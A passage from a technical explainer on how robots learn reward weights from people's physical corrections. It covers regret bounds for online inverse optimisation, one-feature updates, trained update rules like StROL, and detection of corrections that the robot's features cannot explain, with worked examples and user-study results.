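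For costs in general, √T is the best possible rate. Sakaue and colleagues improve on it by using the fact that e · ΔΦ is never negative here. They add a squared term to the cost, which becomes

−η(θ − θ̂) · ΔΦ + η²((θ − θ̂) · ΔΦ)²,

where η is a small positive number. The cost is zero at the robot's current weights. An algorithm called the online Newton step keeps the robot's total cost within a constant times d ln T of the total at θ*. Writing r for e · ΔΦ, this means that

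Σ (ηr − η²r²) ≤ constant × d ln T.

If r lies between 0 and B and η is at most 1/(5B), each squared term is at most a fifth of the corresponding linear term. So the sum of r, and with it the regret, grows no faster than d ln T.

The squared term gives the cost curvature only along ΔΦ. The online Newton step adds up the curvature from all past rounds in a matrix H and multiplies each new step by the inverse of H. Suppose H is diagonal, with 9 for height and 1 for tilt, and the next correction changes both features equally. The height weight then moves only a ninth as far as the tilt weight, because earlier corrections provided a lot of evidence about height. The Kalman filter's gain matrix has a similar effect.

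Updating the matrix takes about d² operations, and projecting the weights back into their allowed region takes about d³ when the region is a ball. Earlier methods with logarithmic regret tracked the region of weights consistent with past choices, adding a constraint each round. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that the fastest-learning of these methods needs at least on the order of d⁵T³ operations per round. With 10 weights (d = 10) and 1,000 rounds (T = 1,000), that is 10¹⁴ operations, compared with about a thousand for the Newton step.

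In 2026, several papers removed T from the bound altogether. Dewasurendra first reached a total regret proportional to d, but with a method whose work per round grows like T to a power proportional to d. Cai and colleagues then found an efficient rule. In the notation for corrections, with v for ΔΦ divided by its length, it is

s = √(vᵀH⁻¹v), H ← H + (τ/s)vvᵀ, θ̂ ← θ̂ + αH⁻¹v,

where the last step uses the new H, and α and τ are constants. Here s measures how new the direction of the correction is. It starts at 1 and shrinks along directions that have come up before.

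Each correction reduces the squared error, now measured with H, by at least α times the regret term, but it can also add up to α²s². Under gradient descent, H never changes, so s stays at 1 and the total added grows with T. Cai and colleagues show that the total of s² is at most 4d/τ by tracking the sum of the inverse square roots of H's eigenvalues, which starts at d, cannot fall below zero, and drops by at least τs²/4 each round. The usual analysis instead tracks the logarithm of H's determinant, and the ln T arises because that logarithm has no upper limit.

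*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered the regret bound from d to √d. No method can do better, because if each of the first d rounds tests a new feature with a weight of random sign and size 1/√d, the learner guesses wrong half the time, and each wrong guess adds 2/√d to the regret. Sakaue's learner chooses its proposals at random and keeps no weight estimate that a planner could use. The number of optimisations per round can reach dT raised to a power proportional to d, which is too many for a robot.

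Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, soon achieved √d with an ordinary estimate of the weights and one planner call per round. They noticed that each addition to H in Cai and colleagues' rule is permanent and inflates the measured error from then on, so the additions must be small. Their learner cancels an addition once the weight estimate has moved far enough from its value when the addition was made. The arithmetic in round t grows like td² + t²d, or about d² ln T on average in a variant that skips minor additions. For a robot arm with a few dozen weights, either is likely to be minor compared with the computation needed for replanning.

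Language models did much of the mathematics. Cai and colleagues credit their main result entirely to an automated system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they checked the proof themselves. Sakaue reached the √d result through long discussions with GPT-6 Astra and, with AI assistance, used the proof checker Lean to verify that the guarantee exists.

These bounds improve on the perceptron's only after many rounds. Suppose that θ* and all vectors of feature totals have length at most 1, and that the person always returns the best option. After T rounds with d weights, total regret is then at most 2√T for the perceptron, about 20.8d for Cai and colleagues' algorithm, and less than 13√d for Gupta and colleagues'. With two weights, Gupta and colleagues' bound drops below the perceptron's after about 80 rounds, and Cai and colleagues' after about 430. With the grocery system's 219 weights, this takes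 about 8,900 and 5.2 million rounds, respectively.

### Combining the two settings

Someone who pushes a robot arm rarely returns the best trajectory. Cai and colleagues point out that their proof only requires the returned option to be at least as good as the proposal under the person's true weights, and the same is true for Gupta and colleagues. Regret is then the shortfall relative to what the person returned, which may be much worse than the best trajectory.

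Informativeness connects this quantity to coactive regret. If every correction supplies at least a fraction κ of the possible gain, the shortfall relative to the best trajectory is at most 1/κ times the shortfall relative to the returned one. Gupta and colleagues' bound, divided by κ, is therefore an upper limit on total coactive regret for any number of rounds. With two weights and κ = 0.5, this limit is about 36, whereas the perceptron's bound of 4√T grows with T.

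This argument requires zero slack, but slack can arise when a person stops correcting the robot. In the three-route example with true weights (0.5, 1), the person pushed the robot from route a to route b and then stopped, although route c was worth 0.1 more. The push supplied four-fifths of the possible gain. In every later round, regret is zero relative to the person's choice but 0.1 relative to the best route, so total regret relative to the best route grows without limit even though the robot does what the person asks.

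Harmful corrections break the condition that the main proofs of Cai and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues rely on. Sakaue and colleagues handle these corrections with MetaGrad, which runs the Newton step with many learning rates in parallel. If D is the total amount by which the returned options fall short of the best ones, the regret relative to the returned options grows no faster than d ln T + √(D d ln T). *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) extends Gupta and colleagues' cancelling rule to remove T from this bound as well, which leaves √d + d^(1/4)√D.

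| Method | Growth of total regret | Work per round besides one planner call | Options the person may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (Bärmann and colleagues) | √T | d | Any |
| Online Newton step (Sakaue and colleagues) | d ln T | d² and a projection | The best |
| Self-normalised metric (Cai and colleagues) | d | d² | At least as good as the plan |
| Matrix weights (Sakaue) | √d | Up to (dT)^O(d) further optimisations | The best |
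| Cancelled additions (Gupta and colleagues) | √d | td² + t²d | At least as good as the plan |
| Mixture of learners (Sakaue) | √d + d^(1/4)√D | Several learners at once | Any |

In some problems, the learner can detect a bad correction. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) studies choices such as picking a fixed number of items from a list, where each observed choice shows that some weights are larger than others. If the choices imply that the first weight exceeds the second, the second exceeds the third and the third exceeds the first, at least one choice was wrong, and the algorithm restarts. With C wrong choices, the regret grows no faster than (C + 1)d ln d. Robot trajectories lack the exchange structure that this method depends on, so a single push rarely shows that one weight is larger than another.

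### Low regret with the wrong weights

None of these guarantees means that θ̂ is close to θ*. Doubling all the weights leaves every plan unchanged, so data about which option is best can determine only the direction of θ*. Cai and colleagues add that no amount of data can distinguish two sets of weights that lead to the same choices. Oki and Sakaue give this as a reason to measure regret, since parts of θ* that never affect a choice cannot be learned accurately.

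The example of one push and two weights shows the difference. The robot ended up with weights of (−0.6, −0.8) on height and length, while the person's were (−1, −1). It took the low route, as the person wanted, so its regret was zero and nobody corrected it again. Suppose it then moves to another table, where one route has feature totals (4, 3) and the other (3, 3.9). The person slightly prefers the second route, scoring it −6.9 and the first −7. The robot scores the first −4.8 and the second −4.92, so it takes the first. The error in its weights, which had no effect on the first task, now leads to a regret of 0.1.

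A regret bound holds for any sequence of scenes, so it covers this mistake, but it does not predict when the mistake will happen. A robot that has worked for a year in a kitchen without a laptop may have very low regret even though its laptop weight is completely wrong.

Sometimes a single choice does reveal the weights. Oki and Sakaue note that if the set of options is curved, like the surface of an ellipsoid, only one direction of θ makes a given point the best. The scalar example has this property, so if the person returns the best height, 2, the robot can conclude that θ* is 2. This inference fails when the person gives only an improvement. The ideal person in that example stops halfway, at 1, and a robot that took this for the best height would wrongly settle on a weight of 1.

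Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, separates the regret, θ* · ΔΦ, from a measure of how well the learned weights explain past choices. This second quantity, −θ̂ · ΔΦ, is how much higher those weights score the robot's proposal than the person's choice. A bound on one gives no bound on the other. For example, if all the learned weights are zero, every trajectory gets the same score and the second quantity is zero, although the robot's plans may be terrible. Bounds on the total of e · ΔΦ, such as the one for gradient descent, limit both.

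A finite total regret does not limit the number of mistakes. A total of 18 could come from nine mistakes with a regret of 2 each or 1,800 with a regret of 0.01 each. Kitaoka proves that the number of mistakes is finite when some set of weights makes every correct choice beat all the alternatives by a fixed margin. Problems with whole-number variables and a single best answer in each round have such a margin if the set of possible problems is limited. Robot paths that vary continuously do not, because a slightly different path is always available at almost the same reward.

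## Corrections that change the wrong weights

It is hard to push a seven-jointed arm and change only one feature of its motion. Someone who presses down on the forearm to lower a mug may also turn the wrist and tilt the mug. Losey and colleagues call this an unintended correction. The feature-difference update treats the accidental part of the push as evidence of what the person wants, just like the intended part.

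Suppose the robot must learn the weights on height and tilt, while the weight on path length is fixed at −1. The person's true weights are −1 on height and −0.5 on tilt. The robot starts with the right weight on tilt but 0 on height. The person pushes the arm down, which lowers the height total by 2, lengthens the path by one unit and accidentally raises the tilt total by 1. For the two learned weights, ΔΦ is therefore (−2, +1). With α = 0.25, the estimate moves from (0, −0.5) to (−0.5, −0.25).

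Under these weights the old path still has a slightly higher reward, so the person pushes again in the same way. The estimate becomes (−1, 0). The height weight is now correct and the robot takes the lower path, but tilting the mug no longer reduces the estimated reward.

Each push raised the true reward by 0.5 and brought the estimate closer to θ* overall, reducing the distance from 1 to 0.56 and then to 0.5. The convergence condition concerns this overall distance, so a single weight can still move away from its true value. To restore the tilt weight, the person now has to straighten the mug by a total of two units.

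### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the person means to change only one feature at each timestep. The robot first has to work out which one. If only weight i is wrong, an ideal correction should change the feature totals in the same direction as replanning with a different value of that weight:

J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_r) / ∂θ̂_i.

This is the i-th column of the matrix J in the Kalman filter. A real push won't match it exactly, so the model gives a higher probability to feature differences that lie further along J_i:

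P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|).

The absolute value is there because the person may want the weight to go up or down. The robot picks the feature with the highest likelihood and keeps only the part of the correction that concerns that feature.

Computing J_i directly would mean replanning with a slightly different value of each weight, which takes too long during a push. The published rule therefore assumes that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. J_i then points along a single axis, as (0, …, 1, …, 0), and J_i · ΔΦ is just the i-th entry of ΔΦ. The most likely feature, i*, is the one whose total changed most, and the update becomes

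θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(0, …, ΔΦ_i*, …, 0).

In the mug example, the robot picks height because 2 is greater than 1. The first push changes the estimate to (−0.5, −0.5), and the second changes it to the person's true weights, (−1, −0.5).

This comparison is another reason to normalise the features. If a designer measured height in centimetres and tilt in radians, the value for height would almost always be larger.

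### When the largest change is the accident

Suppose the wrist turns further, so that ΔΦ is (−1, +1.5) and the path length stays the same. The push still improves the trajectory, raising its reward under the true weights by 0.25. Starting again from (0, −0.5), the full update gives (−0.25, −0.125) and reduces the distance to θ* from 1 to 0.84. The one-feature rule changes only the tilt weight, which gives (0, −0.125) and increases the distance to 1.07.

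A smaller step size wouldn't help, because the robot has discarded the only useful part of the push. With the full update, a small enough step towards a better trajectory is guaranteed to improve the weights, but the one-feature rule doesn't have this guarantee.

The arm's shape can also make one feature's total depend on another feature's weight. Suppose that raising the height weight by one unit raises the height total by 1 and lowers the tilt total by 1.5, so J_height is (1, −1.5). Raising the tilt weight by one unit lowers the height total by 1.5 and raises the tilt total by 3, so J_tilt is (−1.5, 3). A person who wants to reduce only the height weight, and corrects the robot perfectly, produces a ΔΦ of (−1, +1.5), but the simplified rule changes the tilt weight instead.

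Computing J_i exactly doesn't fix this. The values of |J_i · ΔΦ| are 3.25 for height and 6 for tilt, which favours tilt by about 16 to 1, because J_tilt is the longer vector. If the robot divided each J_i by its length before comparing them, height would score higher, but only by 1.80 to 1.79.

The person may also want two changes at once. Suppose each weight affects only its own feature, each correction equals the remaining error in the weights, and α is 0.5. The full update halves both errors in one step. The one-feature rule halves one error and then the other, so it needs two steps. Because the robot updates at every timestep, one long push can still correct several weights in turn. With ten wrong weights, though, the one-feature rule would need ten times as many steps as the full update.

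### Tests with simulated and real people

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules on their simulated point robot, again keeping the weight on path length fixed. The robot had to learn a weight of 0.5 on closeness to the table and leave the weight on its distance from the person at 0. When a simulated person corrected it accurately, both rules produced the same behaviour.

A second simulated person pushed the robot with random errors and a bias towards their own body. This person corrected the robot at 5.24 timesteps on average under the full update and 3.56 under the one-feature rule. With the full update, the robot first learned that its distance from the person mattered, and the person then had to undo this. The simulation suits the one-feature rule because the person had only one thing to teach.

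The user study used the same JACO2 arm as the 2017 study. Twelve people from the Berkeley community, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, corrected how the arm carried a cup. In one task, only the weight on table distance was wrong; in the other, the weight on cup orientation was wrong too. Everyone used both rules on both tasks. The table gives the one-feature rule's results relative to the full update.

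| Measure | One weight wrong | Two weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of final and true weights | No significant difference | Higher |
| Regret of the final plan | Not lower | Lower |
| Final error in cup orientation | Smaller | Smaller |
| Final error in table distance | Larger | Smaller |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Interaction time and force | No significant effect | No significant effect |

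The one-feature rule's benefit on the dot product depended on the number of wrong weights (interaction F(1,81) = 13.07, p < 0.01). A dot product also rises when the weights get larger, so it doesn't measure direction alone. The lower regret in the two-weight task is better evidence because it concerns the path the robot would take.

The result for table distance in the one-weight task was significantly worse (p < 0.001). The arithmetic above suggests a reason. If a downward push tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the robot changed the weight on cup orientation, which was already right, and learned nothing about the table. With the full update, the robot would have learned at least something about the table from the same push. Losey and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

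The one-feature rule's better performance when two weights were wrong is more surprising, since it should then need more updates. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule helps more as teaching becomes more complex. Participants may also have adapted to the rule by correcting one feature at a time, since the researchers told them which rule the robot was using and how the two rules differed, though not how to teach the robot.

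The one-feature robot, which changes only one weight per timestep, made fewer updates in the wrong direction to both the cup weight (F = 44.91) and the table weight (F = 22.02). Part of this difference is built into the comparison, because changing fewer weights gives the robot fewer chances to change one wrongly. But participants also rated the one-feature robot as better at updating what they meant to correct (p = 0.031) and as needing less undoing (p < 0.01). They didn't rate their own teaching as more successful.

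Unlike the 2017 analysis, this one included a term for each participant, so its statistics are less likely to overstate the evidence. But better final weights didn't lead to less work, and there was no overall difference in the regret of the path the arm followed, so the benefit would appear mainly in what the robot did next.

### The estimate as a moving state

With either rule, the designer still doesn't know which weights a person can teach, or how quickly. Bajcsy and colleagues answer this in their 2021 work on pedestrians by treating the learner as a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule. The state z combines the person's physical state with the robot's estimate θ̂, and the person's actions are the inputs that change z. Reachability analysis, a tool from control theory, then computes which states the system can reach.

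The designer chooses a target, such as all states in which θ̂ is close to θ*. Let l(z) be the distance from z to the target, with zero or negative values inside it. Working backwards from a final time T, where V_T(z) = l(z), the computer calculates

V_t(z) = min{ l(z), min_u V_{t+1}(f(z, u)) },

where u is the person's action and f gives the next state. V_t(z) is the closest the system can get to the target in the time left. If it is zero or less, some sequence of actions can teach the robot θ*. The earliest time at which this can happen is the best-case time to learn. Replacing the inner minimum with a maximum gives the worst case, in which the person delays learning for as long as possible.

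Suppose θ̂ starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the target is any estimate of at least 1.9. If each correction has a ΔΦ between 0.25 and 1, reaching the target takes between four and 16 corrections. Without the lower limit, a person could make such small corrections that the estimate might never reach the target. Bajcsy and colleagues set such limits by excluding actions that are too improbable for a person with the weights θ*.

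The same analysis can reveal weights that people cannot correct. Suppose every push that an arm's joints allow changes height and tilt in the ratio −1 to 1.5. The one-feature rule then updates only the tilt weight, so no sequence of pushes can correct the height weight.

Bajcsy and colleagues used worst-case times to plan a left turn for a self-driving car when an oncoming driver might go straight or turn. The car had to follow a path that was safe in either case until it calculated a 90% probability for one of them, and could then commit to a plan for that case. When the car initially treated both as equally likely and committed after about 0.33 seconds, a time chosen by rule of thumb, the smallest gap between the cars averaged −0.76 metres, which means they overlapped. With the computed worst-case time, the gap averaged 0.55 metres. The car also ended an average of 3.42 metres from its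 goal, compared with 6.88 metres for a car that guarded against both possibilities throughout.

The analysis considered only actions that the driver model assigned a probability of at least 0.27, so learning about a less predictable driver could take longer. The analysis is also limited to small problems. Bajcsy and colleagues use examples with two or three physical variables and one learned parameter, far fewer than a robot arm would need, and leave approximations for higher-dimensional problems to future work.

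### Training a better update in advance

Reachability analysis shows a designer where a learning rule fails but doesn't change the rule. In *StROL*, short for Stabilized and Robust Online Learning, Mehta and colleagues train a neural network to supply the change. The robot updates its weights by

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(g + ĝ),

where g is the original update and ĝ is the network's correction term. In their experiments, g compares the next state with the push to the next state without it, instead of comparing whole trajectories.

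The squared error ‖e‖², with e = θ* − θ̂, serves as a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity that equals zero at the desired state and is positive everywhere else. If every step reduces it, the estimate moves towards θ*. With g̃ = g + ĝ in place of ΔΦ, the earlier step-size condition becomes

α²‖g̃‖² − 2α(e · g̃) < 0.

Mehta and colleagues call the set of human actions that satisfy this condition the "basin of attraction", and the network is meant to enlarge that set. *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* (Losey, 2025) extends the condition to any learner that follows the gradient of a loss, including neural networks that choose actions directly. Distance from θ* is harder to interpret for these networks because many different weights can produce the same behaviour.

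The robot can't check the condition during a task because it doesn't know θ*. Training takes place beforehand, on simulated people:

1. Draw true weights θ* from a prior, along with a robot state and a current estimate θ̂.
2. Find the action that would bring the original update closest to θ*.
3. Add random noise to that action, and a constant bias if the designer expects one.
4. Adjust the network to lower the left side of the condition, summed over many simulated actions.

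The sum means that a large gain on one action can outweigh a loss on another, so training doesn't ensure that every action satisfies the condition. Completing the square shows what the network learns:

α²‖g̃‖² − 2α(e · g̃) = ‖e − αg̃‖² − ‖e‖².

The last term doesn't depend on the network, so training minimises the squared difference between the step and the remaining error. For a given push, the best step would take the estimate to the average θ* of all the simulated people who might push that way in that situation. This average is the posterior mean under the designer's prior and model of human behaviour. Computing it online is too slow, so training approximates the calculation in advance.

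Mehta and colleagues limit the length of ĝ to the length of g. The network can therefore cancel a step, double it, or turn it by up to 90 degrees, but can't reverse it. When the person does nothing and g is zero, the weights don't change. Without a limit, the network could override the person and keep pulling the estimate towards weights that the prior favours. If the limit is too tight, the network has little effect. Mehta and colleagues let the designer choose the limit, and suggest giving the network more influence when the person seems less skilled.

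### Results in simulation and with users

Mehta and colleagues compared their method with the original update, the one-feature rule, and a rule that ignores pushes the known features can't explain. They also trained a network to produce the whole update without the original rule.

In a driving simulation, a robot car learned whether each of 250 simulated drivers would change lanes and pass. In a second simulation, 100 simulated people taught a robot arm. One group wanted it to reach for the plate and avoid the cup, and the other wanted the opposite. The prior had two peaks in both simulations, and all methods started from its average.

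When the simulated people behaved as they had in training, StROL had significantly lower error in the driving task and lower regret in the arm task than every alternative. When their behavior was noisier and more biased than in training, StROL still had lower regret than every alternative in the arm task. In the driving task, it was no longer significantly better than the original update (p = 0.051), and it performed about as well as two of the other methods. When the arm's prior was wrong, StROL was not significantly better than the original update (p = 0.40) or the one-feature rule (p = 0.30).

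Mehta and colleagues report that the method can still beat the alternatives with an inaccurate model of people if the designer gets the prior right, or with no prior if the designer gets the model of people right. A wrong prior, unlike no prior, steers the robot towards the wrong weights.

In the user study, 12 people from the Virginia Tech community taught a Franka arm three ways of carrying a cup past a plate and a pitcher. The training prior included the right weights for two of the tasks but not the third. Participants spent significantly less time correcting the arm with StROL than with either the one-feature rule or the rule that ignores unexplained pushes, and final regret was lower. They also rated StROL more intuitive and a better learner. With both older rules, some people corrected the arm for a long time and still left it with high regret.

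The study did not test a robot that used the plain feature-difference update, so it shows that StROL beat the one-feature rule but not how much either improves on the original update. StROL's prior also contained the answers to two of the three tasks, which its competitors lacked. The published averages combine all three tasks, so it is hard to tell how well StROL handled the one outside its prior. A fairer test would give the older rules the same prior, for example by having them choose among its peaks.

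### A fixed restriction or a trained rule

In the mug example, the two remedies go wrong in different ways. As before, the first push gives a ΔΦ of (−2, +1), the robot's initial estimate is (0, −0.5), and α is 0.25. Suppose 90% of the simulated people who would push this way have weights of (−1, −0.5), and the other 10% have weights of (0, 0) and bumped the arm by mistake. The ideal trained rule moves the estimate to their average, (−0.9, −0.45), and the required ĝ is within the limit. The next table gives the distance from θ* for two people who push the arm this way. The first tilted the mug by accident. The second has an empty mug, doesn't mind tilting it, and has true weights of (−0.6, 0).

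| Rule | New weights | Distance, accidental tilt | Distance, empty mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full feature-difference update | (−0.5, −0.25) | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| One-feature rule | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Ideal trained rule | (−0.9, −0.45) | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The trained rule is by far the best for the first person, because it classifies the push as typical of someone with those weights. It is the worst for the second person, because nobody in its training data wanted the mug moderately low without caring about tilt. It therefore infers a strong preference where the person has a mild one, and treats the tilt as an accident.

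The one-feature rule needs no prior, simulated people or training, and a designer can see why it changed a weight. But it infers what the person meant only from the size of each feature's change. Abi Nader and colleagues also restrict which weights can change, but they use speech, which is better evidence of what the person meant. Ngui and colleagues' environment edits avoid some accidental changes.

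A trained rule can recognise more complicated patterns, such as a downward push that usually tilts the cup, but only if the simulated people make the same mistakes as real ones. Mehta and colleagues simulate each correction as the push that would teach the robot best, plus a random error. *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of people taking over from a robot that is learning to act, gives reason to doubt that real mistakes follow this pattern. Across about 40,000 recorded steps of human intervention, the interventions didn't consistently improve the robot's prospects and were further from optimal than people's full demonstrations. Supervisors don't see the robot's whole policy, so they may correct it towards a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side. Random noise around the best push wouldn't reproduce this consistent difference.

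The *Q-OIL* data concern actions instead of reward weights, so they don't show how either remedy would perform with such people. Mehta and colleagues' experiments appear to be the only direct comparison of the two remedies, and two of the four researchers had also developed the one-feature rule. No independent group seems to have tested either remedy with more than a handful of features, where accidental changes should be most common.

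## Preferences that the features cannot describe

The one-feature rule and the trained update both assume that the robot's features include whatever the person is trying to change. Bobu and colleagues consider what happens when this assumption fails. Suppose the robot's only features are height and path length, and the person pushes the arm away because it passes too close to their body. The push also lowers the mug a little, so ΔΦ is not zero, and the robot infers that the person wants the mug lower. It replans closer to the table but passes just as close to the person as before.

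No choice of weights would fix this. A path that keeps clear of the person is longer than the direct one and no lower, so the direct path scores better whenever the weights penalize length. If the weights rewarded length instead, the robot would take detours, but nothing in the features would favor a detour around the person.

More corrections can average out noise, but not this error. If accidental changes in height vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, their average over 100 pushes will typically be about 0.1 from zero. But if pushing this arm sideways always lowers the mug by one unit, the average is still one unit after 100 pushes. The robot never moves away, so the person has reason to keep pushing, and with α = 0.5, each push lowers the height weight by another 0.5. Keeping a full belief over the weights doesn't help, because Bayes' rule only compares the available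 weights with each other and cannot show that all of them are wrong.

### Estimating whether the features explain a push

Bobu and colleagues' solution relies on people not wanting to push harder than they need to. If a much smaller push would have changed the known features by the same amount, the person was probably trying to change something else. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* extends the method and gives this observation model:

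P(u_h | ξ_r; θ, β) ∝ exp(β[θ · Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖u_h‖²]).

Every push is equally likely when β is zero, and as β grows large, the person almost always chooses the best push for their weights. Most methods fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it and treats it as a measure of confidence. If the estimate is low for every θ, none of the robot's possible rewards explains the push.

Ideally, the robot would keep a joint belief over θ and β, but that takes too long while someone is pushing. Bobu and colleagues therefore split the calculation in two. They first assume that the person decides how the features should change and then looks for the easiest push that does it. The easiest push, u*, is the solution to

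minimise ‖u‖² subject to Φ(ξ_r + μA⁻¹U) = Φ(ξ_h),

where U is built from u as in the deformation formula. Maximising the approximate likelihood of the actual push then gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of joint torques. The more effort the person wasted, the lower the confidence.

The second step turns β̂ into p, the probability that the known features explain the push. To do this, the researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and fitted a distribution of β̂ to each kind. If the features explain the push, its likelihood is approximately exp(θ · ΔΦ), as before. Otherwise, the model treats ΔΦ as Gaussian noise, with density

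G = (ν/π)^(m/2) exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²),

where m is the number of features and ν sets how narrow the distribution is. With the usual Gaussian prior, the update becomes

θ̂_new = θ̂ + αwΔΦ,

w = p exp(θ̂_new · ΔΦ) / [p exp(θ̂_new · ΔΦ) + (1 − p)G].

The new weights appear on both sides of the equation, so the robot has to solve for them numerically. The update is the same as the feature-difference update when p is 1 and leaves the weights unchanged when p is 0.

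Suppose a person can push an arm in two directions, down and away from themselves, and the robot's only feature is height. Each unit of downward push lowers the height total by one. The table uses k = 2, λ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and ν = 1, with a starting weight of 0 and assumed values of p.

| | Well-explained push | Poorly explained push |
|---|---|---|
| Push (down, away) | (1, 0.2) | (1, 2) |
| Change in height total | −1 | −1 |
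| Easiest push with the same effect | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Wasted effort | 0.04 | 4 |
| β̂ | 50 | 0.5 |
| Assumed p | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| w | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| New height weight | −0.50 | −0.20 |

The feature-difference update would change the weight to −0.5 in both cases, because ΔΦ is the same. The new rule makes a smaller change after the second push, but still a larger one than a probability of 0.1 might suggest, because the rule approximates the normaliser. Choosing between the two explanations requires properly scaled probabilities, and exp(θ · ΔΦ) is not properly scaled. In this example it is about 1.2, while G is only 0.21, and no value of ν would bring w below about 0.35.

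The designer therefore has to tune ν on recorded pushes. If ν is much too high or much too low, G approaches zero and the robot learns from every push again. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification* lists the lack of an automatic calibration method as a limitation.

### Tests with recorded and live corrections

For the recorded pushes, the researchers asked 12 people to each correct a JACO arm carrying a cup by changing its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the cup's orientation. The robot didn't learn while they did this. Afterwards, the researchers calculated β̂ as if the robot had known only some of the features, so those features could explain the same push well in one calculation and poorly in another.

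Well-explained pushes had significantly higher β̂ (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), while β̂ for poorly explained pushes was close to zero. But calculated from the F value, this difference accounts for only about 2% of the variance in β̂ left after the other factors in the analysis. Many well-explained pushes must have had low estimates too, so a single push is often weak evidence. The poorly explained pushes still produced sizeable feature differences, so the ordinary update would have changed the weights in response to them.

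Another 12 people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, then corrected the arm while it learned. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In each pair, the robot had the relevant feature for one task but not the other. Everyone used both the ordinary update and the confidence-based one, without knowing how either worked.

When the robot lacked the feature, the confidence-based update had lower regret (p = 0.001), measured as the difference in feature totals between the ideal and actual paths. Its weights also moved around less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, the two updates did not differ significantly on either measure. That is encouraging, but with only 12 participants, a small loss in performance could easily go undetected.

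Participants reported less unintended learning with the confidence-based update. The paper reports F(1,7) = 9.15 and p = 0.0046, but that F value with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.02, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Participants did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because the update only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, and a robot with no feature for distance to the person will still pass too close to them, however accurate its β̂.

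### When the confidence estimate is wrong

The features can appear to explain a correction well even when they cannot describe the preference behind it. If someone wants the mug kept away from a lamp above the table, they may push the mug straight down. This is also the easiest way to lower the mug, so β̂ is high and the robot changes the weight on height.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification* reports a similar failure with full demonstrations. Twelve people moved a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot had features only for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every set of weights. From another, some people's paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that they were trying to avoid it. Its confidence fell when it used all 12 demonstrations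 together, because not all of the paths avoided the laptop.

The opposite error also occurred when the robot had the right feature, distance from the table. The best path under that feature lowered the cup immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked poor. The method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people move.

Adding features makes detection harder. Suppose the robot in the table also has a feature for sideways distance from a laptop. Together, the two feature changes now determine both parts of the push, so u* equals u_h and even the push away from the person appears perfectly efficient. Bobu and colleagues avoid this extreme by estimating β separately for each feature. But the same push has a β̂ of 2 for the laptop feature alone, compared with 0.5 for height, so the robot may still attribute the push to the laptop.

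### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature when β̂ falls below a threshold, which suggests that a feature is missing. The person gives several feature traces, which are movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, they move the gripper from above the laptop to a distance they are comfortable with, and repeat this in different directions and from different heights. Ngui and colleagues' environment edits use the same kind of sequence.

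The robot trains a small neural network to give each state a value between 0 and 1. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to pairs of states, with feature values in place of rewards. Every earlier state on a trace should have a higher value than every later one. The robot also trains the network to give the first states of all traces about the same value, and to do likewise for the last states. A few minutes of teaching can train the network because ten traces of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, provide 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 pairs of equal value.

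The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, returns to the push it couldn't explain, and applies the one-feature rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls feature traces a purely supplementary form of feedback, because they don't show how much the feature matters. The original push provides that information here. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to offline learning, where a person teaches the features one at a time and then demonstrates how to combine them.

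The reward is still linear in the enlarged list of features, so the robot can still use the same fast update. The coactive regret bound still applies, but errors in the learned feature add slack in every round, so the bound on average regret no longer falls to zero.

Bobu and colleagues compared this approach with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. Both methods had the known features, and an expert provided the data. With feature traces, the learned rewards were closer to the true ones in all three tasks (F(1,595) = 335.5), and the resulting paths were better (F(1,596) = 15.0). The F values imply that the choice of method explains about 36% of the remaining variance in reward error but only 2% to 3% in path quality, so much of the improvement in the reward function made little difference to what the robot did.

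In a user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds each gave ten traces for each of three features. Because of the pandemic, they used a simulator and dragged the robot arm with a cursor. The features they taught were much better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096). Rewards built on these features were more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot.

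However, the researchers told participants which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed a robot arm away probably knows that it was too close, but may not know how to demonstrate a feature such as comfort. The person also has to interrupt the task to teach the feature with traces before the robot can respond properly to the push.

### Learning without a list of features

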